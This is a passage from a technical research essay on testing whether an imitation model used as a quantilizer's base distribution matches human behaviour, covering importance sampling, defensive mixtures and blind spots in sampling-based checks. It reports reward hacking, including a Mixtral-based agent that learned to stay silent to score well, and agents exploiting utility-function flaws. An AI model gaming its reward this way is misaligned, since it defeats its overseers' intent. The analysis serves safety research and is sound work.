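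| Rounds of 500 queries | m(B) = 0.00001 | m(B) = 0.000001 | m(B) = 0.0000001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61% | 95% | 99.5% |
| 3 | 17% | 84% | 98% |
| 5 | 5% | 74% | 97% |
| 10 | 0.2% | 54% | 94% |

If m(B) starts at the original value of 0.00001, the loop probably finds B within a few rounds and corrects it. If m(B) starts 100 times lower, ten rounds usually aren't enough, and all the later rounds appear to confirm that the imitator is accurate. Ten rounds use 5,000 human answers, whereas 5,000 free demonstrations would contain about 25 actions from B.

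These figures assume that retraining changes the probabilities of only the actions people check, but a neural network may also change its probabilities for actions missing from the new data. If each round of training halved m(B), about a third of runs starting at 0.00001 would never find B, however long they continued. But if B is similar to A, training on A could make B more likely. Using ratings instead of exact probabilities could undo even the progress on E, because the developer might make E more likely if people rated it highly.

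A similar problem occurs in active learning, where a learning program chooses which examples people should label. Dasgupta's *Two faces of active learning* gives an example with four groups of points on a line, containing 45, 5, 5 and 45 per cent of the data. The program has to find the best dividing point between two classes. Its first few random examples will probably come from the two large groups, so it places the boundary between them. It then keeps requesting labels close to that boundary and never checks one of the small groups, whose labels it already predicts with high confidence. Even with infinitely many labels, it ends up with an error rate of 5 per cent, although the best dividing point has an error rate of 2.5 per cent.

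Dasgupta describes methods that avoid this by keeping every classifier that is still plausible, instead of only the best one so far. If any two of them label an example differently, the program requests its true label. In the four-group example, some plausible boundaries run through the overlooked group, so the program requests labels there.

*The End of the Beginning of Active Learning*, a blog post, describes another approach, in which the program picks examples with probabilities based on how useful they are for choosing between good classifiers, then corrects for the uneven sampling with importance weights. The tester's weight for B is already right, so this would not help to find B.

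### When a better imitator gets a worse score

Search-engine researchers have worked with incomplete human judgments for decades. To compare search systems, they need to know which documents are relevant to each query, but people cannot read them all. Researchers usually use pooling, in which people judge only the top results from several systems and all other documents are treated as irrelevant. A relevant document that every system ranks too low is therefore left out of the pool and wrongly treated as irrelevant.

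Zobel (1998), in *How Reliable are the Results of Large-Scale Information Retrieval Experiments?*, examined pools from TREC, an annual workshop series that compares search systems. Zobel found that the systems' relative performance seemed reliable, but that researchers were overestimating recall, the share of relevant documents that a system finds, because many relevant documents had probably never entered the pools.

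The comparisons can also become unfair as collections grow. *Bias and the limits of pooling for large collections* (Buckley, Dimmick and colleagues, 2007) studied a TREC collection of about a million news stories. Most search systems ranked documents containing words from the topic's title first, and a large collection had so many of these that they left no room in the pool for other relevant documents. One system instead built its queries from relevant documents in an older collection. It contributed 2,750 documents to the pool, of which about 405 were relevant and came from no other system. If it had not contributed to the pool, its score would have been 23 per cent lower, because researchers would have treated those 405 or so documents as irrelevant.

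Reusing human answers to compare imitators could have the same effect. Suppose a tester has checked A and E but not B, and a developer then builds a perfect imitator. If the tester scores each imitator by the share of its actions in R that people have confirmed as human, the original imitator gets 80 per cent and the perfect one 44 per cent. The perfect imitator scores worse because it takes B as often as people do, and the tester has no record of people taking B.

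Buckley and colleagues looked for this bias by scoring each system with and without the documents that only its own research group had found. They warn that the test will not work if all the systems are very similar, because such systems will find mostly the same documents. A tester who compared several tilted versions of one imitator would face the same limitation, because none would be likely to find B.

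### Asking people to search

People can look for examples themselves instead of labelling what a model finds. Attenberg and Provost compared the two approaches in *Toward optimal allocation of human resources for active learning* (2009), while working on a system to keep advertisements off objectionable web pages. Such pages were rare, sometimes fewer than one in 10,000. They tested both approaches on six sets of text, including pages about guns and pages with adult content.

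Searching for equal numbers of examples from the rare and common classes was much more effective than labelling the examples the model classified with low confidence. With 10,000 common examples for each rare one, neither random selection nor selection by low confidence could reliably find a single rare example in 10,000 draws. On a set of newsgroup posts, the model improved quickly and then stopped improving for a long time. It misclassified some groups of rare examples with high confidence, so they were not selected for labelling until the lower-confidence examples had run out.

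For the newsgroup posts, searching was worthwhile unless finding an example took about eight times as much effort as labelling one. Attenberg and Provost found that online workers could find several hundred rare pages, each costing about twice as much as labelling a page. When searching took eight times as much effort on the newsgroup data, a combined approach did better still, in which people searched until the model's improvement slowed and then labelled the cases it was uncertain about.

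The experiment's main weakness is that the researchers simulated searching by drawing examples at random from each class, instead of having people search. Real people may look in the same obvious places and miss less common kinds of examples. Attenberg and Provost suggested guiding them away from examples that the model already recognised.

The tester could ask people to write useful plans that the imitator seems to have missed. Suppose half of these plans are in R, and those in R contain A, B and E in the usual human proportions. Ten such searches would then miss B only 4 per cent of the time, while 500 draws from the tilted imitator would miss it 61 per cent of the time. If each search costs eight times as much as an ordinary query, the ten would cost as much as 80 queries.

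Finding B this way does not reveal h(B), because someone trying to think of unusual plans may come up with things that people rarely do. The tester still needs free demonstrations to learn whether people take B more often than the imitator does, but now knows which group to look for. The tester could also add the human-written plans to the proposal.

### Asking when plausible models disagree

The imitator can also query the demonstrator while it is working. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) describes an imitator that weights many possible models of the demonstrator by its confidence in each, and updates the weights as it observes the demonstrator's actions. It ranks the models by weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least α times the total weight of that model and all those ranked above it. With a smaller α, it keeps more models.

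The imitator takes each action with the lowest probability that any of the remaining models gives it. If the models disagree, these probabilities add up to less than 1. With the leftover probability, it hands the choice to the demonstrator, who acts freely rather than picking from a list of suggestions.

Suppose only two models remain, one that matches the human distribution h and one that matches the flawed imitator m. The two models' minimum probabilities are 0.004 for A, 0.00001 for both B and E, and 0.99099 for everything else. They add up to 0.99501, so the demonstrator chooses about one action in 200. The method immediately removes nearly all of the excess weight on E. B is still much too rare, with a total probability of about 0.000035, because the imitator hardly ever chooses it and the demonstrator seldom acts.

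But the demonstrator's choices will eventually correct the error about B. A single choice from B is 500 times as likely under the right model as under the wrong one. If the two models start with equal weight and α is 0.01, one such choice is usually enough to eliminate the wrong model. The demonstrator chooses from B about once in every 200 choices, or once in every 40,000 actions overall.

This difference between B and E also appears in the theory. One of the paper's theorems limits the probability of any event that would have been very unlikely with the demonstrator in control, provided the true model stays among those the imitator keeps. The reverse need not hold, so there may be events that only the demonstrator would cause. The imitator does approach the demonstrator's behaviour over time and asks for help less and less often. In a toy example with about half a million possible models,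 it asked an average of 487 times in 32,768 steps.

The guarantees require the true demonstrator to be among the models the imitator starts with. They also require α to be well below the true model's initial weight, which the designer would have to estimate. If α is a thousandth of that weight, the true model has at least a 99.9 per cent chance of staying among the plausible ones throughout. However, the limit on requests for help becomes much weaker as α shrinks.

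Cohen, Hutter and Nanda acknowledge that the first requirement is often unrealistic, because no computer model will match a person exactly. If every plausible model gives B a probability of 0.00001, their predictions for B are identical and don't cause the imitator to query the person. This could easily happen if a developer trained several neural networks on the same data, since they might all give the same actions too little probability.

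## Do the missed actions matter if the quantilizer samples from the same imitator?

A quantilizer that uses the imitator as its base distribution will seldom take actions that the imitator almost never proposes, so a tester who samples from the same imitator may not need to worry about missing group B. This argument is strong, though incomplete, if the test is meant to limit the harm the agent does, but much weaker if it is meant to certify that the imitator matches people or to improve the imitator.

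### The case for sampling from the imitator

In the worked example, a quantilizer with t = 0.005 chooses only actions in R. If it breaks ties in proportion to the imitator's probabilities, it chooses A 80 per cent of the time, E 20 per cent and B 0.2 per cent. People choose B more often, 0.5 per cent of the time. Five hundred draws from the quantilizer would include about 100 actions from E and one from B, so the tester would mostly be checking what the quantilizer will do.

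A bound on the agent's expected cost supports this argument. Let c(a) be the harm from action a that the utility function leaves out, and assume that it is never negative. The quantilizer's probability for any action, Q(a), is at most m(a)/t, so

Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ (1/t) · Σ m(a)c(a).

Now write m(a) as h(a) · [m(a)/h(a)], and let M be the largest value of m(a)/h(a) for any action. Then

Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ (M/t) · Σ h(a)c(a).

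The agent's expected cost is therefore at most M/t times the expected cost of letting people act. Only over-weighting can make M large. B's ratio is 1/500, and the bound would be the same if it were 1/1,000,000.

In the example, M is 100 because of E, so the quantilizer's expected cost can be up to 20,000 times that of people. In the worst case, it nearly reaches this limit. If each action from E costs 1 and all others cost nothing, the expected cost is 0.00001 for people and 0.1996 for the quantilizer, against a limit of 0.2. If the base distribution were h, the limit would be 0.002 and the quantilizer's expected cost would be 0.0011.

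If the imitator proposes something that people never do, M is infinite and there is no limit. Carey gives a theorem showing that when an agent may take an action that never appears in the human distribution, its true performance can be arbitrarily bad, however good the demonstrations are.

By contrast, an imitator that never gives an action more probability than people do has an M of at most 1. For this reason, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda designed their imitator to under-weight every action. They point out that people keep the chance of most truly devastating events below 1 per cent. Raising an event's probability from one in a billion to 1 per cent should therefore worry us much more than raising it from 1 to 2 per cent.

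The bound depends on hidden costs never being negative. If some human actions had large hidden benefits, these could offset the harm from other actions in the human average, and an agent might take only the harmful ones. Carey's version of the guarantee allows hidden benefits up to a fixed limit, but weakens as that limit rises. With no limit on hidden benefits or costs, any strategy other than exact imitation can do arbitrarily badly. Under-weighting would then matter too, because an agent that rarely took B would lose B's benefits.

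### What samples can establish about the largest ratio

A tester could avoid the ratio by asking people to judge the harm directly. If they found nothing harmful in 500 actions drawn from the quantilizer, the rule of three would put the chance of harm below 0.6 per cent per action. Finding nothing harmful in 500 untilted draws from the imitator would be much less useful. It would put the chance of harm under m below 0.6 per cent, but the limit for the quantilizer would be that figure divided by t = 0.005, which is 120 per cent and rules nothing out.

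Direct judgement works only if people can recognise the harm. Taylor and colleagues give the example of a system that writes novels. It might be less intelligent than its human overseer and still plagiarise without the overseer noticing, because some bad actions are easier to carry out than to detect. A limit on m/h requires only that people seldom cause harm, whether or not anyone can recognise it.

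Samples cannot prove such a limit in general. A similar problem arises in differential privacy, a standard for protecting personal data. Its strict form requires that changing one person's record never makes any output of an algorithm more than a fixed number of times as likely. *Property Testing for Differential Privacy* (Gilbert and McMillan, 2018) proves that no finite number of samples is enough to verify this for an unknown algorithm. The proof compares an algorithm that meets the standard with one that breaks it only on a very rare output. Whatever sample size a tester chooses, that output can be rare enough that the tester cannot reliably tell the two algorithms apart.

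Gorla, Jalouzot and colleagues (2022), in *On the (Im)Possibility of Estimating Various Notions of Differential Privacy*, went further and showed that no method is guaranteed to detect every violation. They also found a method with guarantees, but it requires probabilities that change gradually from one output to the next. Written plans don't have this property, since adding "not" can reverse a plan.

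Finding a single violation is easier, and software such as the library in *DP-Auditorium* (2023) searches for violations. Someone testing an imitator can also compute m(a). But h(a) is in the denominator, and when it is small, it is hard to estimate by counting human actions. If E never appears in 500 human actions, h(E) could still be as high as 0.006, which is six times m(E). To show that the imitator over-weights E at least tenfold, the tester would need about 30,000 human actions with none from E.

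If people could report h(a) exactly, as earlier calculations assumed, the tester could establish a weaker limit. Suppose that n draws from the quantilizer include no action with m/h above some number k. With 95 per cent confidence, such actions make up less than 3/n of what the quantilizer does. Splitting the expected cost into two parts gives

Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ (k/t) · Σ h(a)c(a) + (3/n) · (largest possible cost).

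This resembles a relaxed form of differential privacy, which ignores violations with a total probability of at most δ. Gilbert and McMillan found that a finite number of samples can verify the relaxed form, but an error of about δ requires at least about 1/δ² samples. Exact reports would reduce the number to about 3/δ. With 500 queries, δ is 0.006, which may be acceptable if the worst action wastes an afternoon. If it is a catastrophe, the tester might want a δ of one in a million, which would take 3 million queries.

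### Situations the tester never tried

All these limits apply to the situations in the test. Drawing from the imitator shows where the agent will act, but only if the agent later faces similar situations. Cohen and colleagues prove a theorem about what can happen when the situations differ. For every model of a person that an ideal Bayesian imitator considers, it also considers a second that behaves identically until some unprecedented event, so observations from before the event cannot distinguish the two. After the event, the second model pursues the agent's utility as effectively as possible.

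If describing the change takes Δ extra bits, the imitator gives the second model at least about 2^−Δ times the weight of the first, however much earlier data it has. If Δ were only 10, this factor would be about 1/1,000. A quantilizer with t = 0.001 could then almost always choose behaviour that no person would show, and a test done before the event would show no sign of this.

The theorem is about an idealised imitator, and Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that current systems are too weak to show this exact failure. But they found a related one in Mixtral, an open language model. They trained an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation and rewarded it when the student's replies sounded positive. The original Mixtral model played the student and also served as the base distribution. They limited the agent's Kullback–Leibler divergence from that base to 10 nats (units of information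 based on natural logarithms) in some runs and 20 in others. A quantilizer with t of about 1/22,000 would also stay within 10 nats.

With 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then usually said nothing either, which scored a neutral 0.5. Another language model, GPT-3.5, compared this agent's transcripts with the original model's and preferred the original's in 89 per cent of cases. With 10 nats, the agent was silent less consistently, and GPT-3.5 preferred the original's transcripts in 85 per cent of cases.

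Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 training conversations had a teacher who kept responding with silence, though they did not count such conversations. So the base model probably overestimates how likely this behaviour is. The researchers expect such behaviour to be fairly unlikely in direct samples from an imitator, but an agent trained for reward can seek it out. A tester would therefore do better to sample from the finished agent than from the untilted imitator.

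### What fills the top fraction

Under-weighting does not affect the bound, but it can affect how much harm the agent does within that bound. If an action is missing from the top fraction, other actions take its place. The table shows what a quantilizer with t = 0.005 chooses for four base distributions, again with ties broken in proportion to probability.

| Base distribution | A | B | E | Ordinary actions |
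|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitator | 80% | 0.2% | 20% | 0% |
| Imitator with B raised to its human probability | 40% | 50% | 10% | 0% |
| Imitator with E lowered to its human probability | 80% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 20% |
| People | 44% | 55% | 0.1% | 0% |

If E is harmful, correcting the error about B halves the harm, because actions from B replace half of those from E. The bound doesn't change, because m(E) is still 0.001. Correcting the error about E reduces the harm much more, cutting E's share of the agent's choices from 20 per cent to 0.2 per cent, and this is the error that the imitator's own samples reveal. The agent then has to fill a fifth of its choices with ordinary actions.

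The benefit of restoring B depends heavily on where E ranks relative to A and B. If E scores slightly below them, restoring B removes E from the top fraction completely. If E scores slightly above them, it makes up 20 per cent of choices whether or not B is present.

A harmful action may well score highest when it exploits a flaw in the utility function. In Carey's pinball task, for example, a player can trap the ball between two bumpers and keep nudging the table to earn points. If E were such an exploit, adding more legitimate plans with lower scores would not displace it.

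Missing actions matter more when they are the cautious ones. Suppose A means carrying out a plan immediately, B means asking a supervisor first, and the utility function scores them equally. Each action from A does 1 unit of hidden harm, and no other action does any. The expected harm would be 0.44 for a quantilizer based on people and 0.80 for one based on the imitator. The bound is 0.80 in both cases, so the guarantee holds even though losing B nearly doubles the expected harm.

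This applies only if asking scores well. If the utility function rewards finishing the task but not asking or declining, those options will not reach the top fraction even with a perfect imitator. Designers can choose how to score them. Cohen and colleagues discuss an agent that may decline to act, and note that giving unfinished sequences a utility of zero would encourage it to act whenever it could.

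### When the imitator cannot do what people do

Taylor and colleagues say the main difficulty with quantilizers is finding a base distribution that is safe to sample from but whose top 1 per cent will probably solve the task. Over-weighting some actions can make the imitator less safe to sample from, while under-weighting others can make its top 1 per cent less likely to solve the task.

In the Sudoku example from *Rényi divergence as a secondary objective*, the imitator usually fails because it cannot use the person's method. A quantilizer based on that imitator will usually fail too, unless t is very small.

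Suppose, for illustration, that people complete the grid correctly in 90 per cent of attempts and the imitator in one of 10,000. With t = 0.01, a quantilizer based on the imitator succeeds only 1 per cent of the time. To succeed every time, it needs t = 0.0001, which allows it to make any other top-scoring action 10,000 times as likely as it was under the imitator. A quantilizer based on people could succeed every time with t = 0.9, which allows it to make an action only about 1.1 times as likely. Under-weighting useful actions can therefore make an agent less safe, because the designer has to lower t to get the task done.

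The post also considers weaker penalties for departing from the imitator. These could let the AI solve the puzzle by its own methods, but would give little assurance that it was solving it the way a person would. The post suggests that the solution may require something like Christiano's proposal, in which the human and the imitator each try to act like the other.

A tester would probably notice the problem in the Sudoku case. There is only one correct grid, so a strong enough tilt would send every draw to it, and people would report that they reach it 90 per cent of the time. The agent would also keep failing. B's absence is harder to notice because A is just as useful.

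Christiano describes a more awkward case in Arbital's *Against mimicry*. A person stacks some blocks in about 3 seconds and succeeds 95 per cent of the time. A robot needs 10 seconds to stack them, but it can fail just as a person does. By many measures of similarity, the robot imitates the person best by failing every time. A quantilizer based on this robot would always fail, whatever the value of t.

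The ratio m/h would not identify the better robot. The robot that always fails has a ratio of 20 for failure, so the bound on its cost is finite. The robot the person wants stacks the blocks slowly, which the person never does, so its ratio is infinite and the bound gives no protection. A tester who rejected every action with a high ratio would also reject slow stacking, so people still have to judge whether an unfamiliar action is acceptable.

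### Choosing t and certifying the imitator

If a run misses B, the estimate of h(R) is about 0.0040 instead of 0.0090. A designer who used this estimate to choose the largest t for which every choice is still useful would set t at 0.004 instead of 0.009. The quantilizer could then amplify an action's probability by up to 250 times instead of 111.

But if the agent samples from m, the designer should use m(R) instead of h(R). With t = 0.009, only 56 per cent of the agent's choices would be in R, because m(R) is 0.00501. A computer can estimate m(R) without asking anyone. The false estimate of h(R) matters more when the designer uses it to judge how safe or capable a quantilizer based on people would be.

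The missed actions also matter when someone certifies the imitator as faithful, because the certificate has to cover errors in both directions and the test can miss the larger one. Suppose a company certifies the imitator in the example, and another team then uses it with a utility function that ranks B highest. At t = 0.005, a quantilizer based on people would choose B every time. One based on the imitator would choose B 0.2 per cent of the time, which is less often than the 0.5 per cent at which people choose it without any selection.

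Certifying a small overall distance would not solve the problem. If the total variation distance between m and h is d, the imitator can give a group G at most d more probability than people do. A quantilizer will therefore choose G with probability at most (h(G) + d)/t. In the example, d and t are both about 0.005, so this limit is above 1 and rules nothing out. The certificate would be useful only if d were much smaller than t. Cohen and colleagues found a similar weakness in agents whose total variation distance from a trusted policy is limited. Even with a perfect imitation of that policy, only actions that are optimal for the flawed utility function become more likely.

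### Improving the imitator

The blind spot is also serious when a developer uses the test to find training data. As the retraining example showed, repeated rounds can correct E while leaving B almost unchanged. The resulting agent may be safer, but it will not learn useful things that people do but the imitator almost never proposes.

Involving the imitator in collecting data is still useful, because small errors can lead it into situations that people would have avoided, where it has no human examples to follow. In their review of earlier work, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda explain that if an imitator learns only from situations the demonstrator reaches, and has an error rate of ε there, the upper limit on its errors when it acts alone for T steps grows as T²ε. Ross and Bagnell reduced this to Tε with a different training procedure, for environments where the imitator can approximately recover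 from mistakes. With 100 steps and an error rate of one in 10,000, the limit falls from 1 to 0.01.

Ross and Bagnell's procedure trains the imitator on situations its own earlier actions lead to, but the demonstrator still chooses what to do in them. A developer could do the same here by letting the imitator act until it reaches a new situation, then asking people to act freely from there, so that B still appears as often as it does in human behavior.

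## Do defensive mixtures fix the problem?

A tester can try to guard against groups like B with a defensive mixture, which draws part of the sample from a second source instead of the tilted imitator. How well this works depends on the second source. B is more likely to appear in the sample if that source is people acting freely or a list compiled without the imitator. Using the untilted imitator makes the test slightly worse, even though it is the easiest source to add and looks like the textbook choice.

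### The bound on the weights

Hesterberg (1995), in *Weighted Average Importance Sampling and Defensive Mixture Distributions*, proposed taking a share α of the draws from a second distribution r. The proposal is then

q(a) = α · r(a) + (1 − α) · q₀(a),

where q₀ is the original proposal, here the tilted imitator with half of its draws in R. Because q₀(a) cannot be negative, q(a) is at least α · r(a), and so

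h(a)/q(a) ≤ h(a)/(α · r(a)).

If r is the target distribution h, the right-hand side is 1/α, so with α = 0.2 no draw can have a weight above 5, however badly q₀ fits h.

This also limits the variance of the estimate of h(R). The variance formula adds up h(a) times the weight of a, so the sum is at most h(R)/α, and

variance ≤ (1/n) · [h(R)/α − h(R)²].

For a rare set, the variance is at most about 1/α times the variance from observing the same number of free human choices. In the worked example, with α = 0.2 and 500 draws, the standard error is at most 0.0095, compared with 0.0042 for 500 free human choices.

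Hesterberg generally gave the original distribution a share of between 0.1 and 0.5 in the mixture. In one test, the task was to estimate the 1 per cent probability that a standard normal variable exceeds 2.326, using 40 draws at a time. Centring the proposal on that threshold cut the mean squared error of plain sampling about 36-fold. Taking a tenth of the draws from the original distribution raised that error by about 10 per cent, and taking half nearly doubled it, but the same draws could then be used to estimate other quantities. For the variable's average, taking a tenth of the draws from the original distribution reduced the mean squared error from about 16 to 0.1.

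### Mixing in the wrong target

Hesterberg recommends mixing the target distribution into the proposal. This is easy when the target is a language model's own distribution, as in the work of Angell and colleagues, because a computer can sample from it and calculate its probabilities. Someone testing an imitator doesn't have that access to the target, h, and may mix in the imitator, m, instead.

The proof then shows that m(a)/q(a) is at most 5. But the test depends on h(a)/q(a), whose limit is now 5 · h(a)/m(a), or 2,500 for group B. A tester who checked m(a)/q(a) would see nothing wrong, because that ratio never exceeds 1.7 in the example.

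The table compares possible second sources, each supplying a fifth of 500 draws. As before, people report h(a) exactly.

| Second source | Weight of a draw from B | Chance of missing B | Standard error for h(R) = 0.00901 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0 | 61% | 0.0071 |
| The imitator | 6.2 | 67% | 0.0079 |
| People acting freely | 2.8 | 41% | 0.0053 |
| An independent source that gives B 5% of its probability and ordinary actions the rest | 0.5 | 0.4% | 0.0021 |
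| People supply all 500 | 1.0 | 8% | 0.0042 |

With the imitator as the defensive component, the weight of B rises above the supposed maximum of 5. The 100 draws from the untilted imitator are nearly all ordinary actions and include B in only one run in a thousand, so the tester has in effect cut the sample from 500 to 400.

Mixing in the imitator still works well against a different problem: a steep tilt can undersample a route that scores slightly lower, even when the imitator assigns it the right probability. If m is close to h for that route, the untilted draws restore it to the sample and keep its weight near or below 1/α. They can't restore a route that the imitator undersamples even without the tilt.

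### Bounded weights and unseen groups

Even with the correct target, limiting the weights does not guarantee that a rare group will appear. In the earlier example of a normal variable with two rare tails, a proposal centred on the edge of the upper tail nearly always missed the lower one and had a variance per draw of about 3,400. Taking a fifth of the draws from the standard normal distribution instead reduces the variance a millionfold, to 0.0034.

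However, 1,000 draws from this mixture still miss the lower tail in 87 per cent of runs, because only 200 of them come from the standard normal distribution and each of those has a probability of 0.0007 of landing there. The mixture makes the rare large errors much smaller, but in the runs that miss the tail, the estimate is still about a third too low. Plain sampling would have a variance of 0.0020, which is lower than the mixture's.

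The observed weights may not reveal the gap either, as Hesterberg warned. A defensive mixture limits the damage when a draw comes from the neglected part. The tester still needs a second source that produces the neglected actions fairly often to make such a draw likely.

People acting freely choose B only once in 200 actions, so relying on them brings back the need for many queries, which importance sampling was meant to avoid. A 95 per cent chance of seeing B takes about 1,660 queries if people supply a fifth of the draws, and about 600 if they supply all of them. The next table shows how the results of 500 queries change with the share that people supply. It also shows what the error would be if B did not exist and people took ordinary actions instead.

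| Share from people | Chance of missing B | Standard error | Standard error if B did not exist |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 61% | 0.0071 | 0.0002 |
| 0.1 | 50% | 0.0060 | 0.0002 |
| 0.2 | 41% | 0.0053 | 0.0003 |
| 0.5 | 22% | 0.0041 | 0.0004 |
| 0.9 | 10% | 0.0034 | 0.0008 |
| 1 | 8% | 0.0042 | 0.0028 |

If B did not exist, the undefended design would be 13 times as accurate as watching people, and a defence would add little to its error. If B does exist, the tester should take about nine draws in ten from people and use the rest, from the tilted imitator, to measure A. The right share therefore depends on whether the imitator neglects something large, which is what the test is meant to find out. Taking half the draws from people is a reasonable compromise here. Its error is nearly the same as that of watching people if B exists, and about an eighth as large if B does not.

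### The price of the defence

A defensive mixture loses more efficiency when the original proposal is very good. *Two-Stage Importance Sampling With Mixture Proposals* (Li, Tan and Chen, 2013) cites earlier work showing that mixing poor components into a nearly perfect proposal can reduce its efficiency by several orders of magnitude. In an example from *A weight-bounded importance sampling method for variance reduction* (Yu, Lu and Li, 2018), the proposal closely matched the ideal one except at the edges, and raising the defensive component's share of the mixture from 0.1 to 0.5 made the mean squared error about ten times larger.

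Their second example seems to show that adding a defensive component can make the estimate less accurate. The task is to estimate the probability, about 3.5 in a million, that many borrowers default together and cost a lender more than a set amount. Over 2,000 repetitions of 10,000 draws each, the typical error was 3.2 in a million without a defensive component, 6.2 in a million when its share of the mixture was 0.1, and 6.8 in a million when its share was 0.5.

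But a one-tenth defence cannot double the true error. The mixture keeps at least 0.9 times the original proposal's probability for every outcome, so no weight can grow by more than a factor of 1/0.9, and the standard error can grow by only about 5 per cent. If the measured error of the defended method is accurate, the undefended method's true error must be at least 5.9 in a million. The undefended method's 2,000 repetitions probably included too few of the rare draws with enormous weights. In that case, missing those draws made the method look better than it was, as in the runs that miss B.

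Yu and colleagues propose setting any weight above a threshold to zero, and they choose the threshold by checking whether averages of small batches look normally distributed. The method relies on the discarded region contributing little to the total. In the worked example, ordinary actions have a weight of about 2 and B about 5. Any threshold between those values would discard B whenever it was sampled, and B accounts for more than half of h(R).

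### Choosing the shares

Hesterberg's bound compares the mixture with plain sampling from the target, not with the original proposal. Owen and Zhou (2000), in *Safe and Effective Importance Sampling*, filled this gap with control variates, which are quantities whose true average the tester already knows. For each component qⱼ of a mixture q, the ratio qⱼ(a)/q(a) has a true average of exactly 1 over draws from the mixture. In a finite sample the average differs slightly from 1, and a regression can use these differences to correct the estimate.

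With the best regression coefficients, the variance is at most

the smallest value of σⱼ²/(n · αⱼ) among the components,

where αⱼ is the share of component j and σⱼ² is the variance per draw when it is the only proposal. The mixture is therefore at least as good as keeping only the draws from its best component, and the tester doesn't have to know which component that is.

If B did not exist, Owen and Zhou's guarantee would be much stronger than Hesterberg's. With a fifth of the draws from people, Hesterberg's bound on the standard error would be 0.0063, while Owen and Zhou's would be 0.0002, the error from 400 draws of the tilted imitator alone. When B does exist, Owen and Zhou's bound is 0.0079, which is worse than the 0.0053 that the mixture achieves without any correction. Their guarantee is only as good as the best component in the list, so it is weak when every component undersamples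 B.

*Optimal mixture weights in multiple importance sampling* (He and Owen, 2014) shows how to choose the shares. The paper proves that the variance is a convex function of the shares, so a computer can find the best combination without getting stuck at a local minimum. Its method is to draw a pilot sample with equal shares, use it to estimate the variance for other shares, and then draw the main sample with the shares that have the lowest estimated variance.

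They tested this on an event that can occur in eight separate regions, each 16 times as likely as the next, with a total probability of about 67 in a million. The mixture had 109 components, 96 of them centred on the eight regions with various spreads. Splitting the draws equally among the components made the estimate about 65 times as efficient as plain sampling. Choosing the shares from a pilot of 10,000 draws made it about 1,660 times as efficient. Control variates added almost nothing in this test.

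He and Owen also set a minimum share, because a very small one may yield too few draws to be useful. In their test, the minimum was a tenth of an equal share, or about 92 of the 100,000 draws in the main sample. They prove that, with their settings, this minimum can raise the lowest achievable variance by at most about 11 per cent.

This minimum would be the main protection for someone testing an imitator. Suppose the pilot takes 50 draws from people and 50 from the tilted imitator. It misses B in 74 per cent of runs. When it does, the estimated variance comes almost entirely from A, which the tilted imitator produces much more often than people do, so the calculation sets the human share to the minimum. If the minimum is 5 per cent, the next 400 draws miss B in 62 per cent of runs. A pilot that misses B thus removes most of the draws from people that might have found it. The tester would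 do better to fix the human share in advance and use the pilot to divide only the remaining draws.

### Counting human actions without knowing their probabilities

So far, the mixtures that include people have required them to report h(a) exactly, even for an action that a person has just taken. This is because h(a) appears in both the numerator and the denominator of the weight h(a)/q(a), where q(a) = α · h(a) + (1 − α) · q₀(a).

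Owen describes another valid way to weight each draw, using only the component it came from. An action that a person took then has a weight of h(a)/h(a), or 1, so the tester can just count it. Only the draws from the tilted imitator still need reports. This estimator has a higher variance than one that uses the whole mixture. With a fifth of the draws from people, the standard error in the example is 0.0066 instead of 0.0053. In *Generalized Multiple Importance Sampling* (2015), Elvira, Martino and colleagues compare many such combinations of drawing and weighting, and find that the choice can matter a great deal even when the proposals are good.

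A more general family of estimators, which He and Owen call multiple importance sampling, lets the tester choose how much weight to give each source for each kind of action. These weights must add up to 1 for every action. A natural rule here is to rely entirely on human counts for groups in R that the imitator gives very little probability, and entirely on the tilted draws for the other groups in R. The tester can apply this rule because m is computable.

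Under this rule, 400 human actions and 100 tilted draws estimate h(R) with a standard error of 0.0036, compared with 0.0042 for 500 human actions. The human actions miss B in 13 per cent of runs. The tilted draws measure A very accurately, and nobody has to report the probability of an action from B. With only 100 human actions and 400 tilted draws, the standard error is 0.0071, the same as with no defence. The tester also has to set the dividing line before seeing the data, and decide which plans belong to the same group.

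### Known routes and human lists

Hesterberg's largest gains came from adding components for particular ways the rare event could happen. The method came from a simulation for an electricity company deciding how much oil to store for the winter. The probability of a shortage was about 0.003. A mixture of the original distribution and one tilted toward shortages estimated the average cost of a shortage about 26 times as efficiently as plain sampling. Hesterberg then replaced the single tilted distribution with seven, one for each combination of the three winter months in which the shortage might build up, and the gain rose to 212 times.

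The list was complete because three months have only seven combinations. Larger lists are possible, and Owen mentions a power grid with about 5,000 ways to fail. But he adds that components of this kind cover only the failures "that we know of", and Group B is a problem because the tester does not know about it.

People may know about B, though. Suppose they list 20 kinds of useful plan that they think an imitator would overlook, and B is one of them. A source that picks from the list at random gives B a probability of 5 per cent, as in the first table. With a fifth of the draws from this source, the test misses B in only 0.4 per cent of runs. The source only has to give B enough probability, because the weights correct for any mismatch with human frequencies.

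The list assigns zero probability to A, so Hesterberg's bound is infinite there, but the tilted imitator covers A well. Hesterberg suggests this approach when the target is unavailable, using several components that together leave no region badly under-represented.

If the list omits B, the defence is no better than mixing in the imitator, and the chance of a miss is 67 per cent. On average, the list beats free demonstrations with the same share if it has at least a 40 per cent chance of including B. A written list also contains only particular plans, whereas B stands for a great many versions of the same idea. To cover the unlisted versions, the tester could have a language model write variations on each plan. The model also provides the probabilities that the weights require, as long as the tester adds up its probabilities of producing a given text from each plan on the list.

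### A second imitator

Training a separate imitator takes less human time than collecting demonstrations, and the tester can tilt it toward useful actions. It does not need to be accurate about B. Suppose it matches the original imitator on A and E, half of its draws land in R, and it supplies a fifth of the proposal. If it under-weights B tenfold, the test misses B in 0.7 per cent of runs. If it under-weights B a hundredfold, the test misses B in 41 per cent of runs, the same as when people supply that share of the draws. If it under-weights B 500-fold, like the original, the test misses B in 61 per cent of runs, and adding ten more imitators of this kind would not change that rate.

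The chance of a miss therefore depends on whether the two imitators make the same mistakes. If the second has a 50 per cent chance of sharing the 500-fold error, and otherwise under-weights B tenfold, the overall chance of a miss is 31 per cent. If the chance of a shared error is 90 per cent, that figure rises to 55 per cent.

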